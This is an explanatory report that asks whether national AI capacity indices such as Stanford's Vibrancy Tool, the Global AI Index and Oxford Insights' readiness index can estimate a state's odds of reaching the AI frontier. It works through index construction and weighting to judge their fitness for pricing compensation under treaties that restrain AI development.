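# National AI capacity indices and whether they can estimate a state's odds of reaching the AI frontier

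## Capacity indices, the AI frontier and the price of restraint

National AI capacity indices rank countries by how well equipped they are to develop, use or govern artificial intelligence. The best known include Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights, and the Global AI Index, which the news company Tortoise Media started. Readers mostly use them to compare countries, but they could have another use now that governments are discussing limits on AI development. Several researchers have proposed that states that agree not to build the most advanced AI should get something in return. How much a state should get would plausibly depend on how likely it was to succeed in building such AI, and an AI ranking looks like a ready-made measure of that likelihood.

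### How a composite index works

All of these rankings are composite indices, which combine many measurements into a single score for each country. *Composite Indicator(s)*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes such a score as a function of indicators and weights, usually a plain average of country figures that the compilers have first put on a common scale.

Suppose an index scores an invented country, Arvenia, on three indicators, or individual measurements, each already scaled from 0 to 100. Arvenia gets 30 for private AI investment, 10 for computing capacity and 80 for AI research papers. The compilers group these indicators into pillars. The "resources" pillar is the average of investment and computing capacity, so Arvenia scores 20 on it. The "research" pillar contains only papers, so Arvenia scores 80. The compilers then choose weights, which set how much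 each pillar counts. With equal weights, Arvenia's total is 50. If resources count for three quarters and research for one quarter, the total is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 35, which is 15 points lower even though nothing in the country has changed.

Averages of this kind also let strength in one area make up for weakness in another, a property called compensability. A neighbour with 50 on all three indicators would tie with Arvenia under equal weights, despite scoring five times as high on computing capacity. That may be harmless in a general picture of a country's AI sector, but it is more of a problem when guessing who could train a very large model, because research papers cannot replace chips.

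Real indicators can diverge just as widely. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford's annual report on AI, puts American private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion, 23.1 times China's $12.4 billion. Yet the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. China led in publications, citations, patent output and industrial robots, while the United States had more top-tier models and higher-impact patents. The investment gap is also less certain than it looks, because private investment leaves out Chinese state funds, which by one estimate put $912 billion into industries including AI between 2000 and 2023. An index that gives most weight to investment will therefore rate China much lower than one that gives most weight to publications.

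### What counts as reaching the frontier

The AI frontier is the capability level of the strongest AI models at a given time. In late 2026 American developers hold it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of all other publicly available models on December 3. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, about three months behind. (An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Engineers call these parameters weights too, but they have nothing to do with the weights of an index.)

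Raschka took Kimi's score on a scale built for comparisons over time and measured the lag from the first day a public closed model had matched that score. That model, Claude Fable 5.1, came out 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag was 93 days because 29 more days had passed. Under a rule that counts anything within 90 days of the leader, Kimi would have been at the frontier in early November and off it a month later, although the model had not changed.

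Whether a state has reached the frontier depends on how far behind the leader still counts. A strict rule would exclude some surprising developers, such as Amazon, whose open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind at its release, compared with 130 days for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The measured gap also depends on the index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points on its index at launch in October, above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53, and below only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Another Epoch comparison, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites, has Chinese models an average of seven months behind the American frontier since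 2023. These figures cover different models and periods, so they do not contradict one another, but a treaty drafter with a six-month rule could count China as inside or outside the frontier by choosing among them. They also cover only released models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones.

The definition also needs a date, because the frontier moves. A state that matched Claude Fable 5.2 in 2030 would very probably be far behind the leader by then. "Reaching the frontier by 2030" must therefore mean coming within the allowed lag of the leader at some point by the end of that year. A later deadline can only raise the probability, since it gives the state more time.

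Estimates of a state's odds also depend on how developers are assigned to countries. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) lists Google DeepMind among the American companies that lead the field, which is right by ownership, but DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain arguably has a frontier developer already if location counts, but is far from having one if ownership does. Joint projects raise a similar difficulty. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers" could feasibly produce frontier models, whereas Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities individually. Both could be right, in which case a middle power has poor odds alone and better odds in a group, and paying one member to drop out lowers the odds of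 the rest.

Once the parties have fixed the lag, the date and the rule on ownership, they can define a state's frontier odds as the probability that the state, or developers based in it, will reach the frontier by that date if the state does not agree to hold back. But if a state does agree and keeps its word, nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened, so no outcome can settle an argument about its odds.

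### The price of holding back

Restraint means a state's commitment not to develop frontier AI, usually in return for something. The state gives up an option that might have paid off, and the simplest way to price such an option is its expected value:

price = frontier odds × value of success

Suppose success would be worth $100 billion to the state. At odds of 1% the price is $1 billion, and at odds of 5% it is $5 billion. Two experts who gave those estimates might well feel that they agreed, since both think success very unlikely, but their governments would be $4 billion apart, with one asking for five times what the other offered. Moving from 90% to 94% also adds $4 billion, but this raises the price by only about 4%, from $90 billion to $94 billion. The formula is thus most sensitive, in relative terms, for states with low odds, which probably include most of the countries the indices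 rank on any strict definition of the frontier.

The formula also ignores the cost of trying, so it overstates what a state could reasonably ask for. If an attempt costs $2 billion whether or not it succeeds, a state with odds of 1% would lose money on average by trying, so it gives up nothing of value by promising not to. A state with odds of 5% gives up $3 billion rather than the formula's $5 billion.

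A second omission shows up in the nearest published relative of the formula, a small game-theoretic model from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Their subject is AI chips with built-in devices for verifying or enforcing rules, and the model asks when two powers would keep an agreement that rests on them. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning a race outside it is worth U(W), and losing the race or ending in catastrophe is worth 0. A state that breaks away first can then expect

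U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D),

where P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe and P(W | D) is the state's chance of winning given that it defects first. The state does better to stay in as long as the product is below 1. With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%, staying in is the better choice unless its chance of winning exceeds about 74%.

Aarne and Petrie apply the same test to the decision to join. The leading state has a higher chance of winning because it starts from a better position. If that chance is 80%, the figures above give 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1, so the leader would hold out for concessions. If P(doom) rises from 10% to 20%, the product falls to 0.96 and the leader would sign without them. With P(doom) at 10%, the product for a state with a 5% chance of winning is about 0.07.

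By this reasoning most states should accept restraint without compensation, whereas under odds × value each could ask for something in return. The results differ because the simple formula sets the agreement's own worth to a state at zero, while the model sets it at 1 for both sides, assuming a very equal deal. Neither value looks right for a small state that fears a race but also expects a treaty to keep it in second place. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, and according to the paper, correcting this could make racing somewhat more tempting. Even so, the model gives a reason to expect that a state worried about the race would accept less than odds × value. It also allows for the laggard to offer concessions to the leader, a possibility that is easy to overlook.

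### Who has proposed paying for restraint

Most writing on the subject calls it benefit-sharing and usually describes the leaders compensating the others. Under O'Keefe's July 2024 plan, member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and coordinate, partly through export controls on chips, to stop non-members from undercutting them. O'Keefe explicitly presents the sharing as compensation for the burdens of the other two commitments. It could consist of subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, support for domestic expertise, or cash. O'Keefe offers no formula, says that nobody is close to knowing what a just scheme would look like, and wants the likely recipients to lead its design.

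*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) comes closer to the bargain described above. It suggests that frontier states could promise other states a share of AI's financial windfalls and useful technologies to keep them from starting risky programmes of their own. If the promise is credible, a recipient may gain more by cutting its AI investment and taking the benefits than by entering an uncertain race. However, in some models of AI competition, sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard, which improves the laggard's chance of winning and draws it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. In terms of the formula, payment in chips or know-how can raise the same odds that the payer is compensating the recipient for giving up. Cash can do so only if the recipient spends it on AI.

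Other proposals use access as the inducement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would restrict exports of the most advanced chips to states that do not comply with international safeguards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, names the distribution of AI resources as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy recommendation from July 2026, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, so their host countries in effect get a place at the frontier in exchange for not racing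 beyond it.

None of these proposals uses a published AI index to set its terms, and no government is known to have used one to price restraint. The government schemes that Dennis and colleagues describe are aid with a diplomatic purpose: an American pledge of $100 million for capacity building and wider access to AI in developing countries, and Chinese support for AI infrastructure in low- and middle-income ones. When researchers sort countries by capability at all, they tend to use a short list. Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China as frontier states in January 2025, and noted that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to join them. Such a list separates the leaders from everyone else, but it cannot distinguish a state with a 1% chance of reaching the frontier from one with a 5% chance. The lack of finer measures may partly reflect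 how early these plans are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains annotated draft treaty text, would leave many details outside the main agreement, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the specifics of inspections to arrangements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A payment schedule could end up in a similar side document.

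An index of capacity might also not suit these plans because O'Keefe wants the benefits to go especially to countries in the Global South that would miss out by default. Paying states by odds × value would do nearly the opposite, giving the most to the states most likely to succeed and next to nothing to the poorest. Frontier odds matter only if the payment is for something the state gives up, not if it is based on need.

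An existing index would be convenient for setting a payment of that second kind, because a third party already publishes it, it covers many countries, and negotiators would not have to build their own. But its scores would have to track a state's odds of reaching the frontier, finely enough to separate the low probabilities on which so much of the price depends. Rival states would also have to accept the scores as an agreed input, meaning a number that all parties take as given when working out obligations or payments. An index could meet one of these requirements without meeting the other.

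## What the main indices measure

Existing indices were designed to measure at least four different things. Vibrancy is the current amount of AI research, investment, lawmaking and public discussion in a country. Capacity is the means to build and use AI, such as skilled people, chips and money. Readiness is a government's ability to use AI in public services, and preparedness is an economy's ability to absorb AI, whoever built it. A country can be excellent at using AI without being able to train a large model, and only some kinds of capacity bear on its chance of reaching the frontier, though news reports often treat all four as measures of who is ahead.

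### Stanford's report and Stanford's score

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index report, an annual volume of charts and statistics. The same team runs the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an interactive website that scores countries, and the two are easily confused. The report's ninth edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), has nine chapters arranged by subject, from research and technical performance to medicine and public opinion, and none is devoted to an overall country score. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) nonetheless lists the report alongside true composite indices such as the Global AI Index.

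*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) defines vibrancy as the level of activity, development and impact of AI technologies in a country. This version covers 36 countries with 42 indicators in eight pillars: research and development, responsible AI, economy, education, diversity, policy and governance, public opinion, and infrastructure. For 2023, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17, the United Kingdom 27.21, India 25.54 and the United Arab Emirates 22.72.

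Activity in this sense includes much that has little to do with building models. Britain came third partly because of its scores in education and in policy and governance. It had the most AI degree programmes taught in English, the only ones the indicator counts, and its parliament mentioned AI more often than any other in 2023. India did well partly because its social media users talk about AI so much.

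The tool also has an Innovation sub-index, which keeps only 15 indicators, mostly on research, models, chips and computing. It comes closer to measuring capacity, although it still includes internet speed and the number of "stars" users give AI projects on the software site GitHub. The United States scored 79.20 and China 53.08. India came third, Japan fourth with only 16.96, and Spain tenth with 11.18. Britain was therefore fifth at best, despite hosting DeepMind. The sub-index clearly separates the two leaders from everyone else, but the countries from fourth to tenth place are within six points of one another, and most of the odds that are hard to estimate would be for countries in that group.

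The latest release of the tool appears to be from November 2025. According to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025), it extends the data through 2024 and streamlines the indicators. AI Spectrum India reports that the team cut the scored indicators from 42 to 23 and the pillars from eight to seven, merging education, workforce and diversity into one Talent pillar. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* lists the new scores as 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China, 21.59 for India, 17.24 for South Korea and 16.64 for the United Kingdom.

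The old and new scores are not directly comparable. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) reports that India rose from seventh place in 2023 to third in 2024, and Britain from sixth to fifth. The 2024 paper, however, ranked India fourth and Britain third in 2023. The most likely explanation is that Stanford recalculated 2023 with the new indicators. If so, India would have gained four places and Britain one under the new method, whereas comparing the two publications would show India gaining one and Britain losing two. The versions are easy to mix up because Stanford HAI's page for the tool still describes the 2024 design. Ullah, writing about the 2025 release, pairs its new scores with per-head results that match the older paper's.

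The scores also describe a year that ended almost two years ago, whereas a lag of months can decide whether a developer counts as being at the frontier.

### Capacity, by scale and by intensity

The Global AI Index comes closer to measuring capacity. Tortoise Media now publishes it through its British newspaper, *The Observer*. Taiwan News reports that the 2025 edition covers 93 countries and uses 108 indicators from 24 public and private sources. Its seven parts fall under three pillars. Talent, infrastructure and the operating environment make up the implementation pillar, research and development (scored separately) make up innovation, and the commercial ecosystem and government strategy make up investment. Fattorini and colleagues counted 83 countries and 122 indicators in an earlier edition, so this index's coverage and indicators have changed too.

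Several of these parts cover things a frontier developer needs. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place*, infrastructure includes computing power and electricity, and the commercial ecosystem covers private investment in AI companies. Talent ranges from leading research scientists to professionals who apply AI in practice, so a country with many competent users and few researchers could do reasonably well on it. Government strategy measures planned spending, which may not happen.

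The top ten in 2025 were the United States, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, South Korea, France, Israel, Canada, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, ranks third partly because the index combines absolute indicators, which measure a country's total AI capacity (scale), with relative ones, which measure capacity against population or the size of the economy (intensity). Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* identifies intensity and strategic investments as Singapore's strengths.

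Combining totals with per-capita figures can raise a small country's score considerably. In a hypothetical case, Country A has 1,000 AI companies and 100 million people, and Country B has 100 companies and 5 million people. The compilers give the highest country 100 points on each measure and scale the other in proportion. On totals, A gets 100 and B gets 10. Per capita, B has 20 companies per million people and A has 10, so B gets 100 and A gets 50. If the compilers average the two results, A gets 75 and B gets 55, although B has only a tenth as many companies.

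India, with its huge population, is the obvious country to rank lower because of this, and *The Observer* places it 17th. Stanford's default ranking, which relies mainly on totals, puts India third and Singapore sixth. The different treatment of population would tend to produce this contrast but cannot explain all of it, because the two indices differ in many other ways.

Taiwan came 16th overall, ranking seventh for infrastructure but only 27th for development, 30th for the commercial ecosystem and 33rd for talent. Taiwan News attributes the weak development score to Taiwan's mostly using AI tools rather than creating new technologies. Yet one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. Taiwan may therefore have modest odds of producing a frontier model but a great deal of influence over everyone else's odds. An index of national AI capacity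 combines the two in one number, but only Taiwan's own odds would affect the price of its restraint as a developer.

China's official counterpart to these rankings is the Global AI Innovation Index, which the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state institute, compiles with Peking University. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports that the July 2026 edition covers 46 countries and has 41 indicators in five pillars: foundational support, resources and environment, research and development, industry and applications, and international cooperation. The United States leads with 78.44 points, China has 60.49, and the third-place country is 20.5 points behind China, at about 40.

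Many of its indicators concern building AI, including the stock of AI computing power, venture capital, the number of high-impact models, and highly cited papers at top conferences. The institute concedes that China still trails in high-performance computing and that the American lead in venture capital has grown. But in its overall scores, the gap between the two countries narrowed from 22.02 points for 2023 to 17.95 for 2025. Because this edition covers 2025, its data are a year more recent than Stanford's.

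### Readiness and preparedness

For years, Oxford Insights used its Government AI Readiness Index to assess how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three pillars (government, technology sector, and data and infrastructure), according to UCLA's *Data Critique*, and covered 188 countries, according to Tashkent Times. For the 2025 edition, Oxford Insights broadened the question to the extent to which governments can harness AI to benefit the public. In the report, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) explain that AI can also help the public through education, health care and the wider economy, and that governments have to manage its harms. They assess 195 countries on 69 indicators in six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience.

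The United States came first with 88.36, followed by France with 80.81 and the United Kingdom with 77.75. China ranked 23rd in 2024, before the redesign. When Oxford Insights published the new edition in December 2025, China was sixth with 75.55, the figure that Cruz reported at the time. That version contained incorrect scores, and Oxford Insights replaced it in January 2026 with a corrected one in which China is eighth. The correction also moved South Korea from eighth to fifth and Vietnam from 57th to 45th.

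Iida and colleagues attribute China's rise to growing evidence of what it can do, citing its research output, domestic chip industry and models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. They may be right, but the index's question, pillars and most of its indicators changed in the same year, so comparing ranks cannot separate a change in China from a change in the index. Spain also rose, from 31st to 13th, when the index changed.

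The corrected pillar scores are more useful than the rank. China scores 78.36 on AI infrastructure and 74.67 on development and diffusion, second only to the United States on both. It ranks eighth overall largely because it scores 49.02 on public sector adoption, well below Mongolia's 69.40. That low score may partly reflect missing information, since Iida and colleagues cite limited transparency about Chinese government initiatives and restricted access to deployment data. They think China would rank higher with complete data and that the gap between it and the United States is "almost certainly narrower" than the ranking suggests.

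The policy capacity pillar is even less relevant to reaching the frontier. It measures a government's ability to design and carry out AI policy and to cooperate internationally. Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom all score the maximum of 100, while the United States and China each score 92.50. Those scores are reasonable for an index of governance, but they are poor evidence that Serbia is better placed than the United States to train a large model.

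The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 economies as of 2023 and averages four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. In its documentation, the IMF says that the index concerns preparedness to adopt AI rather than leadership in inventing it, and advises against using it for ranking because several of the indicators record people's perceptions.

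The 29 indicators in the IMF's AI Preparedness Index include fixed telephone lines, postal reliability, import tariffs and the share of the population with social protection. A reliable postal service suggests good logistics and a working market for online shopping, which produces data and gives firms a reason to adopt AI. Social protection helps workers whom AI displaces. However, only two of the indicators directly measure research and development, one through national spending and the other through scientific publications and patents in frontier technologies. None measures AI chips or the computing power available for training. In a December 2024 revision, the IMF also removed the overall score for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, because it had too little data on Taiwan's digital infrastructure.

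### Totals or amounts per head

A newer index, the WITSA Global AI Index, makes per-head scoring its main principle. The World Innovation, Technology & Services Alliance (WITSA), a consortium of technology industry associations from 80 countries and economies, launched it in September 2026. It is separate from *The Observer*'s Global AI Index. According to WITSA's *No Economy Is Strong Across All Seven Pillars of AI Development* (2026), the index tracks 128 economies and scores 105 of them, using up to 83 indicators in seven pillars: infrastructure, talent, entrepreneurship, use cases, data, policy and investments. WITSA also sells advice to the governments it scores. It publishes no overall ranking, but readers can rank the economies by the composite "Ecosystem Development Score" it gives each one.

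*The Global AI Index 2026, a Diagnostic of the AI Ecosystem Development* (WITSA, 2026) aims to measure how deeply AI capability is embedded in an economy rather than how much of it exists. Scaling by population allows a fair comparison between small economies and much larger ones, but it also produces results that would look strange in a forecast about the frontier. For example, the United States falls below WITSA's benchmarks for talent and data, each of which is the average of the 26 highest-scoring economies. American developers still hold the frontier, presumably because they can draw on a very large total number of skilled people, many from abroad.

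WITSA recognises the difference and publishes an alternative view in an appendix. For 33 indicators where a total is meaningful, including computing power, AI researchers and venture capital, it also scores the absolute amount. It then combines an economy's main score with its absolute score using a geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. In the example of the two countries, A would get √(100 × 50), or about 71, and B would get √(10 × 100), or about 32. B had 55 under the ordinary average, so the geometric mean gives a lower score to a country that is strong per head but small in total. B's score is still over three times what it would be on totals alone.

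WITSA (2026) found that scores on the data pillar, which average 62.8 globally, correlate least with an economy's scores on the other pillars. Entrepreneurship is the scarcest capability, with an average of 30.6, and is among the closest correlates of the overall score. WITSA uses these findings to advise on national strategies, but they also suggest that an indicator on which most countries do well will not distinguish likely frontier developers from unlikely ones.

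A high per-head ranking does not mean that a country is likely to produce a frontier AI developer. Luxembourg came first in the per-head version of Stanford's ranking for 2023 (46.84), ahead of Singapore (43.72) and the United States (27.29), but no frontier developer has emerged there, and few people seem to expect one. Fattorini and colleagues attribute Luxembourg's result to balanced contributions from almost all pillars, particularly economy, policy and governance, and infrastructure.

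American companies attracted $67.22 billion of private AI investment in 2023, or about $200 per resident. Luxembourg, with roughly 660,000 people, could match that rate with about $130 million, a five-hundredth of the American total. But the computing power needed to train a model doesn't depend on the country's population. Stanford HAI estimates that the computing power behind AI models has grown roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022, so a sum that is too small now will probably fall further short next year.

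Switching to totals does not fully solve the problem, because some indicators are themselves rates. In the absolute-value version of Stanford's Economic Competitiveness sub-index, Luxembourg came third with 26.25, just behind China with 27.09. It ranked in the world's top three for growth in AI hiring relative to other hiring, for the share of LinkedIn members who work in AI or list AI skills, and for the net migration of such people per 10,000 members. In a small country, a few people can change these rates. If Luxembourg had 400,000 LinkedIn members, 40 extra arrivals would raise its migration figure by one per 10,000. The same 40 people would barely change China's figure, if LinkedIn covered China well enough to produce one.

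Per-head figures are still the better choice for questions about adoption, such as how widely a country's firms and public offices could use AI. A dense cluster of researchers may also well be more productive than the same number scattered over a continent. A small population does not rule a country out of reaching the frontier. The United Arab Emirates, with perhaps ten million people, was among the top three countries in 2023 for two kinds of AI investment, minority stakes and public offerings, and had produced a significant number of notable models. But it did so by assembling a large total of resources, much of it from state wealth and imported talent, and dividing that total by population would be little help in predicting what its developers could do next.

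### Building AI or adopting it

In an introductory note to the Oxford Insights report, the company's chief executive expects 2026 to bring a clearer split between "model makers", the few nations able to build cutting-edge AI, and "model takers", which manage its effects on their societies. All the indices contain indicators for both, but in very different proportions. The table sorts some of the main indices.

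| Index | Closer to training a frontier model | Closer to adopting AI made elsewhere | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (2024 version) | Notable models, private investment, supercomputers | Internet speed, AI skills across occupations, national AI strategy | Fattorini and colleagues |
| Global AI Index (2025) | Research scientists, computing power, investment in AI companies | Professionals who apply AI | Quantum Zeitgeist |
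| Global AI Innovation Index (2026) | Stock of AI computing power, high-impact models, venture capital | Industrial applications | 刘 |
| Government AI Readiness Index (2025) | Computing capacity, maturity of the AI sector | Online government services, use of AI in the public sector, governance | Iida and colleagues |
| AI Preparedness Index (2023 data) | Research spending, publications and patents | Internet access, mobile payments, digital skills, labour market policies | IMF |
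| WITSA Global AI Index (2026) | Computing power, AI researchers, venture capital, mostly scaled to size | Use cases, public trust in AI | WITSA |

The division is rough, since fast internet and science graduates help with both tasks, and a strong home market for AI may eventually pay for better models. But even on a generous count, only nine of the 42 indicators in Stanford's 2024 version relate closely to training a large model: notable models, foundation models (large general-purpose ones), the datasets behind them, private investment, minority-stake investment, the concentration of AI talent, its net migration, supercomputers and their combined computing power.

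Some of the nine are weaker than they look. Stanford took its computing figures from the Top500 list of supercomputers, which many private companies do not enter, and Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked data on data centres. Stanford HAI's 2026 report counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but this count is also flawed because a data centre may be small or have no AI chips. A negotiator would want to know how many advanced AI chips one developer in a country could bring together for a single training run, and none of the headline indicators measures this directly.

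Counts of notable models mostly record past success. American organisations produced 61 such models in 2023 and Chinese organisations produced 15, which is good evidence that both countries can build them. But many countries have produced none, and because they all score zero, the count cannot be used to distinguish countries with low odds of reaching the frontier from those with very low odds.

Unlike Luxembourg, Estonia is known for its government's use of technology. It ranks 21st in the Oxford Insights index, and its score of 99.63 for public sector adoption is the highest of any country, 50 points above China's. It also scores 96 for policy capacity, more than the United States. The index is designed to reward these achievements, but Estonia scores 54.29 on AI infrastructure, compared with 78.36 for China and 91.77 for the United States.

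Stanford's tool offers little help with Estonia, one of six countries that fell below its threshold for data coverage. The others were Malaysia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Fattorini and colleagues kept all six because of their strategic importance, but warn readers to interpret the results with caution. A treaty on frontier AI might well have to take into account the intentions and resources of Russia and Saudi Arabia.

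Luxembourg and Estonia score much closer together on the Oxford Insights pillar for development and diffusion, at 46.26 and 46.01. The United States scores 88.16 and China 74.67. This pillar is probably the index's closest measure of who builds AI, but "diffusion" includes AI adoption by local businesses, so part of each country's score comes from using models that others may have trained.

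## How raw figures become a country's score

An index's compilers put dollars, supercomputers and social media posts on one scale, then decide how much each should count toward a country's score. These decisions affect how much the indicators relevant to training a large model contribute, and can matter as much as the data. Most of the examples below come from Stanford's 2024 index because Stanford described it in enough detail for anyone to redo the calculations.

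### Dollars and supercomputers on one scale

Fattorini and colleagues start with min-max scaling, which gives the lowest country on each indicator 0 and the highest 100:

scaled value = 100 × (country's figure − lowest figure) / (highest figure − lowest figure)

In 2023 the United States attracted $67.22 billion of private AI investment, the most of any country, and China attracted $7.76 billion. If the lowest country's figure was near zero, the United States scores 100 and China scores 100 × 7.76 / 67.22, or about 11.5.

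The top of this scale is whatever the leader achieved that year, so a country's score can fall while its own figure rises. According to Stanford's latest annual report, Chinese investment had grown by 60% to $12.4 billion by 2025, but American investment had more than quadrupled to $285.9 billion. China's scaled score would therefore drop to 4.3. The American score would stay at 100, because the leader's growth affects only other countries' scores. China's total did fall between Stanford's last two releases, and AIgazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete* describes the newer one as still using min-max scaling. But the indicators also changed, so it is impossible to tell how much the scaling contributed.

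Scoring countries against the leader may be reasonable for estimating frontier odds, since the frontier also moves with the leader. But the frontier is defined by a lag in time, and a ratio of investments can't be converted into months. China's investment as a share of America's fell by more than half in those two years, yet its best model was very close to the best American one in early 2026.

The scaled value also depends on which countries are in the index. If Stanford left out the United States, China, which came second, would score 100 on the same $7.76 billion.

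Most countries get scores close together near the bottom of the scale. Suppose the lowest country attracted $10 million and two others attracted $100 million and $500 million. Those two would score 0.1 and 0.7, although the second attracted five times as much investment as the first. NIPFP, a research institute under India's finance ministry, avoids this in its own index by taking logarithms of skewed investment and patent figures, so that every doubling adds the same amount to the score. If Stanford did the same and kept the same highest and lowest investment figures, the two countries would score 26 and 44, and China would score 75.5 instead of 11.5.

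Taking logarithms doesn't change how countries rank on the indicator itself, but it can change their total scores a lot, because the rescaled indicator is averaged with the others. Logarithms make differences between countries that invest little easier to see, which is useful because what a state gives up by holding back is most sensitive to its odds when those odds are low. They would also put China three quarters of the way up the scale with less than an eighth of US investment, which seems generous as a measure of ability to pay for a very large training run.

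Stanford fills each gap in the data with the median for that indicator and year, so a country can earn points for something that nobody has measured there. If no country has a figure, Stanford drops the indicator for that year and divides its weight among the others.

### How Stanford chose its weights

After scaling, Stanford averages twice. Each indicator has a weight from 0 to 10 within its pillar, and each pillar has a weight from 0 to 10 within the total:

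pillar score = sum of (indicator weight × scaled value) / sum of indicator weights

total score = sum of (pillar weight × pillar score) / sum of pillar weights

Four senior members of the AI Index team each allocated weights according to how relevant the pillars and indicators seemed, and Stanford took the median. Statisticians call this approach budget allocation. The median stops one person with unusual views from moving a weight very far, but it also hides disagreement. For example, judgements of 2, 8, 8 and 10 produce the same weight as four judgements of 8.

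Fattorini and colleagues preferred to set the weights by their own judgement, partly because weights derived from correlations in the data are harder to interpret. They also mention weighting everything equally or, when there is an outcome to fit the weights to, using regression.

These judgements also took account of the quality of the data. The four considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave both pillars only 2 out of 10, largely because the data covered some countries much better than others. They gave the number of foundation models 3 out of 10 because the sources are mostly in English. Three indicators, including the share of job advertisements that list AI skills, got 0 because figures existed for fewer than two fifths of the countries.

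Giving poor data less weight is sensible if the aim is to compare 36 countries fairly, but it also reduces the weight of infrastructure. That pillar got 6, compared with 10 for research and development and 8 for the economy, and Stanford's team says the figure reflects missing information on things such as data centres. Computing therefore counts for less in the total partly because of gaps in the data, even though developers need data centres just as much.

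### What each indicator counts for

An indicator's share of the total is its share of its pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the total. Stanford gives the policy and governance pillar 4 of the 35 points divided among its eight pillars, or 11.43%. Within that pillar, having a national AI strategy gets 10 of the 26 points, or 38.46%, so this indicator makes up 4.4% of the total. The table gives the shares for several other indicators, using the 2024 paper's default weights.

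| Indicator | Pillar's share of total | Indicator's share of pillar | Indicator's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of supercomputers | 17.14% | 27.03% | 4.6% |
| Having a national AI strategy | 11.43% | 38.46% | 4.4% |
| Internet speed | 17.14% | 21.62% | 3.7% |
| Notable models | 28.57% | 12.86% | 3.7% |
| Private AI investment | 22.86% | 15.87% | 3.6% |
| Gender equality among AI talent | 2.86% | 100% | 2.9% |
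| Social media sentiment about AI | 5.71% | 39.13% | 2.2% |
| Number of foundation models | 28.57% | 4.29% | 1.2% |

Having a strategy thus counts for more than all of a country's notable models, and more than three times as much as its foundation models. The team may not have intended this. The policy pillar has only three indicators, so each gets a large share of the pillar's weight, whereas research and development has 11 that count. The gender indicator is the only one in its pillar, so it counts for more than twice as much as the number of foundation models, even though its pillar has the lowest weight.

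The nine indicators closely related to training a large model make up about 25% of the total score. The rest covers things such as publications, patents, legislation and degree programmes. The total is therefore a fairly weak measure of a country's ability to train such a model, unless the other indicators correlate with these nine, as many probably do.

Levy Yeyati (2025) argues that AI readiness indexes reward formal strategies and patents while overlooking countries that put AI to use first, including in their informal economies, and that this puts Latin America and the Caribbean at a disadvantage. This criticism is about measuring adoption, but a strategy document is also weak evidence that a country can build AI, since a government can publish one without funding anything in it.

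Even the published weights do not quite match those used in the 2023 ranking. Exports of semiconductor parts, an indicator in the infrastructure pillar, nominally make up 4.6% of the total, but Stanford had no export figures for any country in 2023. Under its own rule, it would have dropped the indicator. If that 4.6% was spread across the rest of the pillar, as the formula implies, the weight of internet speed rose from 3.7% to 5.1% of the total, and the combined weight of the nine indicators rose from 25% to 29%.

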